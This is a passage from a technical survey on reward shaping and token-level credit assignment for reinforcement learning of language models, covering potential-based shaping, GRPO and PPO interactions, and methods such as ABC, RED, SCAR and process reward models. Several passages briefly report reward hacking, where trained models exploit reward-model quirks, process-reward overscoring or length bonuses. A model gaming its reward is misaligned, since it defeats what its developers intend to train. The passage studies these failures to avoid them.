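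The condition matters even more for text, because nearly every response ends in its own final state. Let $B(y)$ be any bonus on a finished response, such as one for length or for flattering the user. Suppose every unfinished text has a potential of zero and every finished response has the potential $B(y)$. The shaping reward is then zero until the last token, where it equals $B(y)$. If final potentials could take any value, every bonus would therefore count as potential-based, and potential-based shaping would no longer guarantee that the best responses stay the same.

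This inference from Grześ's formula extends to rewards on single tokens. Tokens are only ever added to the text, so each partial response has exactly one history, and the sum of the rewards along that history can always be called a potential. Finding a potential therefore doesn't show that a reward is exact shaping. A token reward that depends only on the text so far is exact shaping if and only if it adds up to the same total for every response to a prompt.

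Two mistakes in code can break the condition:

- A response that hits the length limit has also ended, so its potential must be zero too. Grześ makes this point about any trajectory cut off after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise a long, promising and unfinished response keeps the reward for its promise.
- The discount in the shaping term must match the one in the return. Suppose a programmer copies $\gamma=0.99$ from a robotics library into the formula for $F_t$, but the training algorithm adds up rewards without discounting. The potentials no longer cancel, and each partial response costs 1% of its potential. With an average potential of 0.5, a response of 501 tokens loses about 2.5 and one of 101 tokens about 0.5, which may outweigh a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

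Setting the potential to zero at the end also means that the last token of a good response may carry a large negative shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko keep potentials below 0.9 when the reward for success is 1, so that the final step of a successful episode still has a positive reward. A preference score has no fixed value for success, so a practitioner has to choose the potential's scale from the spread of scores in the data.

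### What exact shaping does in GRPO

GRPO in its usual form adds up the reward of each response and compares the total with the group's average. Exact shaping changes every total by $-\Phi(s_1)$, which changes the average by the same amount and leaves each response's deviation from it unchanged. For example, in a group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and a prompt potential of 0.2, the totals become 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. Their average is 0.05, so the deviations are still 0.75 for the first response and −0.25 for the other three. The standard deviation is also unchanged, so every advantage stays the same, and responses that all had equal rewards before shaping still have equal totals after it.

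Applying the theorem to GRPO is an inference, though a short one, and it holds equally for RLOO and Dr. GRPO because they also compare responses to the same prompt. For any of these algorithms, computing an exact potential at the level of whole responses is wasted work.

*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related cancellation. If every correct response in a group receives the same bonus $C$, the rewards change from 0 and 1 to 0 and $1+C$, and GRPO removes the factor $1+C$ when it divides by the standard deviation. The bonus would still enlarge the update in Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, whereas exact shaping cancels in both algorithms.

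Some versions of GRPO give each token or turn its own credit, usually the sum of the rewards from that point on. The telescoping sum then starts in the middle of the response. If $G_t$ is the original reward still to come at token $t$, the shaped version is

$$G'_t=G_t-\Phi(s_t)$$

Shaping changes each token's return only by subtracting the potential of the text before that token. In the example above, the three tokens of response A receive 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 instead of 1, 1 and 1. The potential therefore acts as a baseline, as PPO's critic already does, and changes the noise in the gradient but not its average. The noise falls if the potential is a good forecast of the final reward, and may rise if the forecast is poor.

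In PPO, potential-based shaping and the critic overlap almost completely. The online notes *Reward Shaping* prove that this kind of shaping lowers the value of each state by its potential and leaves the true advantages unchanged. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several older algorithms, a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that uses the potential as its initial value estimates. The equivalence is not exact for PPO, whose critic is a neural network, but it suggests that shaping is most likely to help early in training, while the critic is still poor.

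The telescoping argument assumes that a token's credit includes every later reward. Some methods credit a token only with its own reward, and for them the telescoping sum doesn't prevent the added reward from changing which responses training favours. Suppose two tokens receive credits of +1 and −1. The credits add up to zero, but the update still makes the first token more likely and the second less likely. In a mathematics experiment in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) centred a step reward so that it summed to zero within each response, then added it to GRPO's advantage. With small weights on this reward, accuracy stayed within three points of plain GRPO's, but with the largest weight it was 12.4 points lower after the same number of updates.

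*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a more severe failure. Wang trained models on ALFWorld's household tasks and had them predict their next observation at each step. The extra reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy from one step to the next. This looks like shaping, and its total over an episode is at most 0.1 in either direction, compared with 10 for completing the task. Yet every run that kept this reward with GRPO's ordinary normalisation collapsed. On ALFWorld, the models ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks.

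Wang points out that the theorem does not apply, because this potential scores the policy's own predictions and is not zero at the end of an episode. But a distortion of 0.1 in 10 could hardly have ruined the objective, and most of the damage came from the normalisation. Wang's software compared individual steps, each with its own reward, across the whole group. When every attempt at a task failed, the prediction reward supplied most of the variation, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled it up to full size. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to success rates of 1% or less. Removing the division returned performance to the level of training without the extra reward. By the same reasoning, an exact potential would not have been safe in this set-up, because no step's credit included the later repayment.

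Normalising before summing causes a milder version of the problem. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models for multi-turn conversations, standardises all the rewards in a group together, then gives each turn the discounted sum of the standardised rewards from that turn on. Its analysis finds that in large groups this changes the gradient's size but not its direction. However, the analysis uses the same number of turns in every conversation. If the number varies, the group's average reward is subtracted more times from longer conversations, and a little of the shaping remains. With no discounting and a prompt potential of 0.2, a conversation of twice the average length would gain 0.2 before scaling. Subtracting the prompt's potential from the potential of every unfinished text removes this effect, because the shaping then adds up to zero.

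### Keeping the total and moving the payments

Redistribution also preserves which responses are best. It splits the score $r(x,y)$ into token rewards $r_1,\dots,r_T$ that add up to it. Training maximises the expected total reward, and each response's total is unchanged, so every policy has the same expected reward as before and the best policy stays the same. This argument does not require a potential function, and it also holds with a KL penalty, provided that the penalty is unchanged.

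Two methods for preference rewards are presented as potential-based shaping, but their guarantees rest on this simpler argument. The first, Attention Based Credit, from *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), splits the score according to the reward model's attention to each token. The proposed potential in the proof is the final score multiplied by the share of attention on the tokens so far. A potential must depend only on the text so far, but the score and the attention both come from the finished response, so two responses that share their first ten tokens and then diverge would give those ten tokens two different potentials. If the model always chose its most likely next token, each partial response would have only one ending, but PPO samples its responses. Even without sampling, the ending would change as the policy changed.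 The proposed potential also ends at the full score instead of zero.

The first version of the method adds the split score to the original one, which doubles every total and leaves the order of the responses unchanged. With a KL penalty, however, doubling the score has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient, so the best trade-off between score and penalty shifts. The second version avoids this problem by taking a weighted average of the split and original scores, which keeps the total constant. Chan and colleagues are cautious about using only the split score, because their proof requires some of the original reward to remain. But the total is also unchanged in that case, so the same responses are still best.

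In *SCAR*, the second method, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, to divide the score into token rewards. They begin their proof by saying they will construct a potential, but instead show that the token rewards of each response add up to the original score. This is a complete proof by the second route, assuming that an empty response scores zero. A reward model may well give empty text a different score, and unless the code corrects for this, every total shifts by that amount. The shift is harmless if it is the same for all responses to a prompt, but not if it varies with their length.

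A practitioner can test a redistribution on saved responses by subtracting the sum of the token rewards from the original score. The difference should be zero, or the same for every response to a given prompt. Response-level GRPO uses only the sum of the token rewards, so redistribution has no more effect there than exact shaping does. It can affect training in PPO, or in a version of GRPO that assigns credit to individual steps.

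### When an early reward depends on later tokens

PPO may not move towards the optimum even if the added reward leaves that optimum unchanged. Both methods compute each token's share of the reward after the response is complete, so the reward at token 3 may depend on token 300. Neither proof covers how this affects PPO's update, so what follows is an inference from the policy gradient.

The exact gradient credits each token with the total reward of the response:

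$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (r_1+\dots+r_T)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

PPO with $\lambda=1$ credits token $t$ only with $r_t+\dots+r_T$, minus the critic's prediction. Normally it loses nothing by leaving out $r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}$. Those rewards were fixed before the model chose token $t$, so they act as a baseline and average out. When they depend on token $t$ they no longer average out, and the update is biased by the missing term

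$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (r_1+\dots+r_{t-1})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The bias can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose the first of two tokens is always the same and the model is equally likely to choose a good or a poor second token. The good response scores 1 and the poor one 0.5. The attention falls mostly on the first token in the good response and mostly on the second in the poor one.

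| Second token | Score | Paid at token 1 | Paid at token 2 | Advantage of token 2, score split | Advantage of token 2, score paid at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| Poor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.15 | −0.25 |

The total rewards are unchanged and the good response is still better, but PPO would make the poor token more likely. A perfect critic would not prevent this, because it learns to predict the split rewards, and neither would more samples.

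Leaving part of the score at the end reduces the bias. In this example, splitting half of the score across the tokens and adding the other half at the last token gives the good token 0.55 and the poor one 0.45. Splitting four fifths, as Cao and colleagues did on two of their three tasks, would still favor the poor token. These numbers are invented to show what can happen and do not estimate the bias in practice. Both papers report faster learning than with a single reward at the end, so the bias cannot be severe in every case. To gauge it for a particular reward model, one can sample several endings to the same partial response and measure how much the reward assigned to the shared tokens varies.

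The bias disappears if each token's reward depends only on the text up to and including that token. One way to do this is to score every partial response with the reward model and give each token the change in score as its reward. These rewards add up to $r(x,y)$ minus the score of the bare prompt, which is the same for every response. Apart from that constant, this is redistribution. It is also exact shaping, where the potential is the partial score and is set to zero at the end of the response. A reward model trained on finished responses may score partial ones badly, and these errors add noise or slow learning, but they can't change which response is best.

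### Bonuses that change the goal

Many dense rewards satisfy neither condition. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each reasoning step that a judge considers sound earns 0.05. A correct solution with five sound steps totals 1.25, and a wrong one with thirty totals 1.5. Halving the bonus does not solve the problem, because a wrong response with 46 sound steps would still score higher than the same correct solution. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, warn that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which course of action is best.

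Subtracting the accumulated bonuses at the last token would turn them into exact shaping and leave each response's total reward unchanged. PPO could still benefit somewhat while its critic is inaccurate, but response-level GRPO would be unaffected because it uses only the total. A dense reward can therefore affect response-level GRPO only by changing what it optimises, so the new objective has to be acceptable to the practitioner.

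With a verifiable reward, the change can be kept small, as in RLRR, where the bonus of about 0.1 is smaller than the gap between the rewards for wrong and right answers. Training can still favor the bonus over accuracy when the model cannot solve every problem, because gaining 0.1 on every response raises the average reward as much as ten percentage points of accuracy. Preference scores have no such gap between right and wrong, so however small the bonus is, it may reverse the order of two responses whose scores differ by less.

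Some added rewards, such as a reward for brevity, are meant to change which responses are best. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that when a length score is added to the outcome reward, its deviation from the group average has a fixed coefficient, regardless of how good the responses are. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by length, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation gives that difference full weight. Multiplying the outcome reward by the length score avoids this, because wrong answers still get zero reward and the pressure on length grows only as the model succeeds more often.

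A bonus that might change which behavior is best can still help when the agent almost never receives the original reward. Wang and colleagues had a language model write reward functions for small grid-world tasks, without restricting them to potential-based form, and trained agents on them with PPO. On a task that requires finding a key and opening a door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without the extra reward and 97.6% with a version that the language model had revised after trial runs. On an easier task, crossing a gap in a strip of lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without the extra reward and 38.2% with a version written in one attempt.

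## Spreading a reward model's score over a response

Redistribution leaves the best response unchanged, so any benefit must come from faster or steadier learning. Most of the evidence comes from PPO, because response-level GRPO and RLOO use only a response's total reward. The methods in this section start from existing preference data or an existing reward model and need no new human labels.

### Four ways to divide one score

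Take a film review of twelve tokens, four to each phrase: "It starts slowly, / the acting is superb / and it ends beautifully". Suppose the reward model gives it 2.4. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The simplest split gives each of the $T$ tokens an equal share, $r(x,y)/T$, which here is 0.2. This takes almost no computation, but it only moves part of the score earlier and contains no information about which tokens mattered.

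Attention Based Credit (ABC) uses the reward model's attention weights. A transformer computes its score at the last position, where each attention layer mixes in information from earlier positions, with weights that add up to 1. ABC averages the last layer's weights over its parallel attention heads, rescales them to add up to 1 over the response, and pays token $t$

$$r_t=\beta\,\alpha_t\,r(x,y),$$

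where $\alpha_t$ is the token's weight. The remaining $(1-\beta)\,r(x,y)$ arrives at the last token as usual. The reward model computes the weights anyway, so ABC is almost free, although fast attention software often does not store them and would have to compute the last layer's weights again.

RED, short for reward redistribution, comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*. It pays each token the change in the reward model's score when that token arrives:

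$$r_t=r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y_{\le t-1})$$

A reward model that processes text from left to right has an internal state at every token. Applying its final layer to each state gives every partial score in a single pass, so RED also takes little computation. The shares add up to the full score minus the score of the prompt alone.

SCAR removes phrases and measures how the score changes. Let $v(S)$ be the reward model's score when only the phrases in the set $S$ remain and blank spaces replace the others. With $n$ phrases, phrase $i$ receives its Shapley value:

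$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the average amount that phrase $i$ adds to the score across every order in which the phrases could be put back. Suppose the first phrase lowers any score by 0.5. Either compliment alone scores 2.0, but both together score 2.9, so whichever is put back second adds only 0.9. The phrase about the acting adds 2.0 in the half of the orders where it comes before the other compliment and 0.9 in the other half, so its share is the average, 1.45.

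For RED, suppose the prompt alone scores 0.3, so the running score goes from 0.3 to −0.5, 1.5 and 2.4. For ABC, suppose the three phrases receive 10%, 20% and 70% of the attention.

| | Slow start | Superb acting | Beautiful ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| ABC, $\beta=1$ | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1.68 | 2.4 |
| RED | −0.80 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 2.1 |
| SCAR | −0.50 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 2.4 |

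Only RED and SCAR penalise the complaint about the slow start. RED gives a larger reward to whichever compliment comes first, while SCAR rewards both equally.

SCAR takes more computation than the other methods. Calculating exact Shapley values requires scoring every subset of phrases, which means more than a million scores for twenty phrases. Cao and colleagues instead use an approximation called the Owen value, which puts the phrases in groups and, when valuing a phrase, adds or removes the other groups only as whole blocks. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of phrases. They also adapt the unit to the task, using single tokens for very short responses, grammatical phrases for medium ones and sentences for long ones. Each unit receives its share of the score at its last token.

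ABC and RED assign rewards to the reward model's tokens, so either the language model must split text into tokens the same way, or the software must match the two sets of tokens by the characters they cover.

### How much comes from knowing which tokens mattered

In 2024, Chan and colleagues compared ABC with equal shares and with the usual sparse reward, using PPO in every case. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model to answer in single-turn dialogue. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward for the reviews, and preference reward models supplied it for the other two tasks. The language models are small and old by current standards, and Chan and colleagues call the dialogue run a proof of concept.

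Cao and colleagues later ran SCAR on similar tasks, also with PPO. They reused Chan and colleagues' code for film reviews and dialogue. They could not reproduce the earlier results for summaries, so they switched to different code and a 1-billion-parameter model for that task.

| Task | Experiments | Sparse | Equal shares | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | ABC | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
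| | SCAR | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | ABC | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| | SCAR | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | ABC | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| | SCAR | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The ABC rows give the average reward during training, so they measure learning speed as well as final quality. The SCAR rows give the reward on test prompts after training.

ABC succeeded most clearly on film reviews, where it reached the sparse run's best reward in fewer than half the steps. On summaries, the confidence intervals overlap. On dialogue, spreading the score equally over the tokens achieved 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point gain, so most of the gain did not depend on information about individual tokens. An automated judge preferred ABC's dialogue responses to those from sparse training 69% of the time, but it was not used to compare ABC with equal spreading.

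Another test replaced the reward model's attention with that of the language model being trained. On film reviews, this did slightly better than splitting the score equally and about as well as the sparse reward. ABC's advantage on that task therefore depended on the reward model's attention.

When Chan and colleagues increased the required length of the film reviews from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160, sparse training became less stable and often lost a good policy it had already found. The sparse runs that did not fail generally scored as well as runs with short reviews. ABC and equal shares both stayed stable at every length. Giving reward earlier can thus help PPO even when the shares are uninformative, because the critic does not have to predict reward as far ahead. But Chan and colleagues did not search widely for better settings, and a well-tuned sparse run might also have stayed stable.

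The equal-shares column is a reason for caution. In the ABC experiments, equal shares did worse than the sparse reward on film reviews and better on dialogue. In the SCAR experiments, the order was reversed on both tasks, although the code came from the same source. The different measures may explain part of this, but changing the set-up can evidently shift results by as much as many of the gains in the table. Cao and colleagues also report a spread of 0.00 over five random seeds for several entries, which is hard to believe for variation between runs.

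SCAR's rewards also rose more than the quality of its responses. On summaries, it scored 2.75 points above sparse training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that SCAR's summaries would be preferred 94% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred them in only 61.2% of comparisons with sparse training and 60.3% with ABC. On dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR to sparse training in 56.3% of comparisons and to ABC in 54.9%. These are still improvements, but much of the extra reward on summaries probably reflects a better fit to the reward model's quirks.

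SCAR's extra scoring did not cancel its faster learning in the one test that compared methods by compute time. On summarization, SCAR with phrases earned more reward than the other methods in the same number of GPU-hours, but SCAR with single tokens fell behind ABC. The test used one run per method.

### Attention may not show influence

Attention weights are never negative, so ABC gives every token a share with the same sign as the final score. If a response with one good passage and one bad one scores well, ABC rewards both. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that mixed responses tend to score near zero, which limits the damage.

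A token can also have a high attention weight without having changed the score. By the last layer, the state at a late token may already contain information about everything before it, so attention to a full stop can reflect the content of the whole sentence. Cao and colleagues show a film review in which ABC gives almost none of the score to the early words and a large share to the final full stop. In the same review, SCAR gives every word of "disturbing to sit through" a negative share, −3.2 in total, and gives "moving" +4.0.

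Li and colleagues found that ABC could lead to lower scores than the sparse reward. They used PPO and a preference reward model to train models to answer questions. With the first LLaMA 7B model, the average score was 1.46 with the sparse reward, −0.43 with ABC and 3.48 with RED. With Llama 3 8B, the scores were 3.97, 2.48 and 5.63. The Llama 3 model had scored 2.51 before reinforcement learning, so training with ABC left it slightly worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the attention weights misdirected the training. They were comparing ABC with their own method, RED, and may have tuned ABC less carefully, but ABC also scored below the sparse reward in their summarization experiments.

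In their noise test, they added random noise to each of RED's token rewards and subtracted the total noise at the last token. The noise was as large as the normal variation among those rewards, yet PPO still did better than with the sparse reward. This helps explain why errors that recur in the same places, such as extra credit for punctuation, matter more than random errors, which average out over many responses.

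### Reward models and incomplete text

RED and SCAR avoid attention weights, but both use the reward model to score partial responses, which it was never trained to score. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained only on full responses may give partial ones arbitrary scores, because the training loss does not constrain those scores.

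In practice, partial scores usually correlate with the final score. *InCo-DPO* (2025) scored the first 100 tokens of responses from Llama 3 8B and found a correlation of 0.81 with the final score. Some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical, which raised the correlation. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) measured a correlation of 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third, on fifty prompts. A high correlation late in a response is almost inevitable, because the partial text is by then nearly the full text.

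RED needs more than partial scores that predict the final result well, because its rewards are the differences between neighbouring scores. Such scores can still jump up at every comma and down again at the next word, and these jumps add noise in PPO. Plotting the partial scores of a few dozen saved responses shows whether the largest changes fall on words that matter.

RED's results vary with the task and the model. On summaries, it raised the average score from 0.218 to 0.222 with LLaMA, from 1.88 to 1.99 with Llama 3 and from 0.62 to 1.67 with Qwen2.5. When GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the model before reinforcement learning, RED's win rate was 9 points higher than the sparse reward's with LLaMA and 5.5 points higher with Qwen2.5, but 0.5 points lower with Llama 3.

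Li and colleagues also report a gain with RLOO on question answering, from −0.08 to 0.25. RED should make no difference to RLOO in its usual form, so the gain must come from something else, such as the use of a version of RLOO that credits tokens separately, or ordinary variation between runs.

SCAR's incomplete texts look less like ordinary text than RED's because they can have gaps anywhere, and the choice of filler may matter. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, tested several fillers in a related method for mathematics. Average accuracy was 53.8% with the padding token, which almost never occurs inside a response, and 50.3% with the end-of-turn token. It was 50.6% when the reward was not divided among tokens, so using the end-of-turn token removed the whole benefit. That experiment used GRPO and a reward model for reasoning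 steps, but the same risk applies to a preference reward model that treats blank spaces as bad formatting.

Another remedy is to train the reward model on incomplete text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* cuts both responses of a labelled pair to the same length and assumes that the winner's opening is also better. The assumption is wrong when the winner starts badly and recovers. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) therefore uses a second reward model as a reference and drops partial pairs that fail a consistency check. Both papers use the resulting scores to guide a model during text generation, so it is still unclear whether the scores help in PPO.

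### Shares from gradients

Two methods from 2026 use gradients to estimate what SCAR measures by removing text. The model represents each token as a vector, called an embedding, and the gradient of the score with respect to that embedding shows how the score would respond to a small change in it. One backward pass gives the gradient for every token.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, applied this to open-ended questions in medicine and science, where a language model judges whether a response meets each of several written criteria. For token $t$ with embedding $e_t$, and a verdict $z$ on criterion $c$, the contribution and the reward are

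$$b_t=e_t^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_t}\log p(z\mid x,y,c),\qquad r_t=\frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}\;r(x,y)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the reward concentrates on a few tokens. The formula preserves the total reward but makes every share positive, as in ABC. A criterion that the response fails contributes nothing, so the method cannot show which words caused the failure. The method needs one backward pass for each criterion that the response meets.

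Zhang and colleagues used a version of GRPO that gives each token its own advantage. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.5 with this method and 39.5 with ordinary GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.1 with the method and 47.8 with ordinary GRPO. On two of the medical datasets, the method matched ordinary GRPO in 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer training steps, though the step count doesn't account for the backward passes.

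The paper also tests simpler shares, based only on the size of the gradient. These scored 38.7 and 38.0 on HealthBench, below ordinary GRPO's 39.5. The paper concludes that they beat GRPO, but the row labelled as ordinary GRPO in its ablation table repeats the untrained model's scores from the main results. In this experiment, then, the gain depended on the direction of the gradient as well as its size.

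Wu and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics. They divided the score of each reasoning step among its tokens and added the result to GRPO's advantage. Average accuracy was 53.8% when the shares were based on the size of each token's estimated influence, 52.6% when shares could also be negative, and 48.0% with ordinary GRPO. Their method changes the total reward instead of preserving it, and the task has checkable answers, so the result is only weak evidence about preference rewards. *reward-lens* (2026) raises further doubt about attribution in general, because linear attribution did not predict which parts had a causal effect on the score in two production reward models.

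### Reward models that score segments and tokens

A reward model can also learn to score parts of a response from ordinary comparisons of whole responses. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, do this for short segments:

1. Start a new segment wherever the language model is very uncertain about the next token. Within a phrase, the next token is usually easier to predict.
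2. Have the reward model score each segment, given the text before it.
3. Average the segment scores of each response, and train the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula so that the preferred response has the higher average.
4. During PPO, normalise each segment's score by the mean and standard deviation typical of its position in a response, and divide the result equally among the segment's tokens.

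The main test used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses with those of a reference model and corrects for length. PPO won 27.1% of comparisons with one score per response, 25.6% with one per sentence, 27.8% with one per token and 31.1% with one per segment. With Llama 3 8B, the win rates were 21.2% for whole responses, 23.8% for tokens and 25.1% for segments. Segments, which are between tokens and sentences in length, did best with both models, so finer rewards did not always help.

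When Yin and colleagues averaged the new model's segment scores into a single reward at the end, the win rate was 27.2%, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model. The gain therefore came from rewarding each segment, not from a more accurate reward model. Normalisation was also essential, since without it the win rate was 19.6%, barely above the 18.9% of the model before PPO. Getting the scale of the rewards right is likely to take as much effort as getting the segments right.

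This method scores each segment directly instead of splitting an existing score. The reward model learns from the average of the segment scores, but PPO maximises their sum, so a longer response with above-average segments receives more reward. Responses averaged 2,257 characters, only slightly longer than the 2,164 with the ordinary reward, but length still needs monitoring.

Yin and colleagues also used an ordinary reward model to score the segments, and the win rate fell to 14.4%, below the starting model. This result may not apply to RED, which also relies on partial scores from an ordinary reward model, because RED uses the changes between those scores as rewards, whereas this experiment seems to have used the scores themselves. Partial scores do not cancel when PPO adds them up, so if they are mostly negative, additional segments tend to lower the total reward. Consistent with this,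 the average response shrank to 691 characters.

Token rewards can also come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) compares the trained model's probabilities with those of the reference model and uses the result as a reward in PPO:

$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

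Each reward depends only on the text up to that token, which avoids the bias that arises when an early token's share of the score depends on later words. The method requires an additional training run, and the reward is only as good as the DPO model. In Li and colleagues' summarization experiments with Llama 3, GPT-4 preferred the starting model to the DPO model 58% of the time.

The most important tokens can also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) learns a weight for each token along with the policy. Only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Token rewards taken from one early checkpoint may therefore be a poor guide to which tokens matter later.

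Other work uses token rewards in preference optimisation, without PPO. *TGDPO* (2025) builds them into the DPO loss. T-REG, a token-level method listed in *ShapE-GRPO* (2026), derives token rewards by comparing the language model's own probabilities under two contrasting prompts, then uses them to guide how DPO distributes credit over a response.

A practitioner can test these shares directly, since they are all estimates. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) defines credit as the difference in expected final reward between the chosen text and an alternative at the same point. A phrase's credit can be measured by sampling a replacement given the text before it, completing both versions several times with the same model, and comparing the average final scores. This takes too much compute to do for every phrase in a training run, but testing fifty phrases from saved responses would show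 whether a faster method at least gets the sign of the credit right.

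## Obtaining new scores for steps and partial success

Dividing a reward model's score among a response's tokens cannot reveal a mistake that the score does not reflect. Learning more about the response requires another source of information, such as people who mark individual errors, further attempts from the same point in the response, a second model, or a more detailed check of the result.

A new signal may be denser in time, denser in value or both, and this affects which algorithms can use it. Scores for individual steps are denser in time. PPO can use them directly, but response-level GRPO keeps only their sum. A graded score for the finished response is denser in value, so unmodified GRPO can use it to distinguish responses that would otherwise tie.

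### Human labels on spans and steps

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark three kinds of error in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable claims, and missing information. Workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed fairly well on which sentence or part of a sentence contained it. The team therefore trained one reward model to check the relevance of each sub-sentence, another to check the facts in each sentence, and a third to score the completeness of the whole answer.

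In PPO, each model's score arrives at the last token of the segment it covers:

$$r_t=\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}[t=T_j^k]\;w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\text{KL penalty}$$

Here $R_k$ is reward model $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of its $j$-th segment. A segment scores −1 if it contains an error and +1 otherwise.

Marking the errors in one response took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65. Comparing four responses took just as long, so Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback costs no more than preferences. Per response, however, the detailed labels cost about four times as much. They were also easier to learn from. The completeness model ordered 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 57% for an ordinary preference model.

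On 200 test questions, people preferred the new method's answer 30.5% of the time and preference-based RLHF's answer 24.5% of the time, a gap that chance could easily produce. The new method had a clearer lead in completeness, at 19.5% to 9.5%.

The formula also rewards length. After training, the factuality model marked about 82% of sentences as factual, so at a weight of 0.5 each sentence added an average of $0.5\times(0.82-0.18)=0.32$ to the reward. The relevance model limited this effect by penalising unnecessary background. Without it, answers grew 76% longer as the language model copied large parts of the source passages.

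A second experiment in the same paper, on toxic text, rewards each sentence by how much it lowers a classifier's toxicity score. This redistributes the reward by the same rule as RED and adds no new information to it. Toxicity still fell to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when the whole score was given at the end.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) collected 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, or about eleven per solution. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict such labels at the end of each step. The labels were so expensive that the team could not test its collection methods at full scale.

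Lambert notes that these labels show whether a step is correct, not whether the solution is on the right path. Five true but useless steps can receive five positive labels. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a wrong step can still help by ruling out an approach.

A PRM's predictions introduce further errors. *VeriGate* (2026) lists bias, poor calibration and reward hacking among the risks. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites tests from 2024 in which PRMs generalised poorly to harder problems and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), adding up the step scores can amplify these errors because the model being trained learns to produce steps that the PRM scores too highly.

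### Scores from sampled continuations

For an agent that uses tools or browses websites, even a person may be unable to tell whether a single action was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that its value has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. The Monte-Carlo reward does this by finishing the partial response several times. For a partial response $s$ and $k$ sampled continuations $c_1,\dots,c_k$,

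$$\hat V(s)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}R(s,c_j),\qquad r_{\text{step}}=\hat V(s_{\text{after}})-\hat V(s_{\text{before}})$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward of the completed text. Suppose three of four continuations succeed before a step and only one of four succeeds after it. The step earns $1/4-3/4=-0.5$. In a full solution that ends with a wrong answer, the rewards might be:

| | Prompt | After step 1 | After step 2 | Finished |
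|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated success | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Reward for the step | | +0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

Four continuations give a rough estimate. If the true success rate were 50% both before and after step 2, the estimate would still drop by at least 0.5 in 14% of cases. Halving the typical error requires four times as many continuations.

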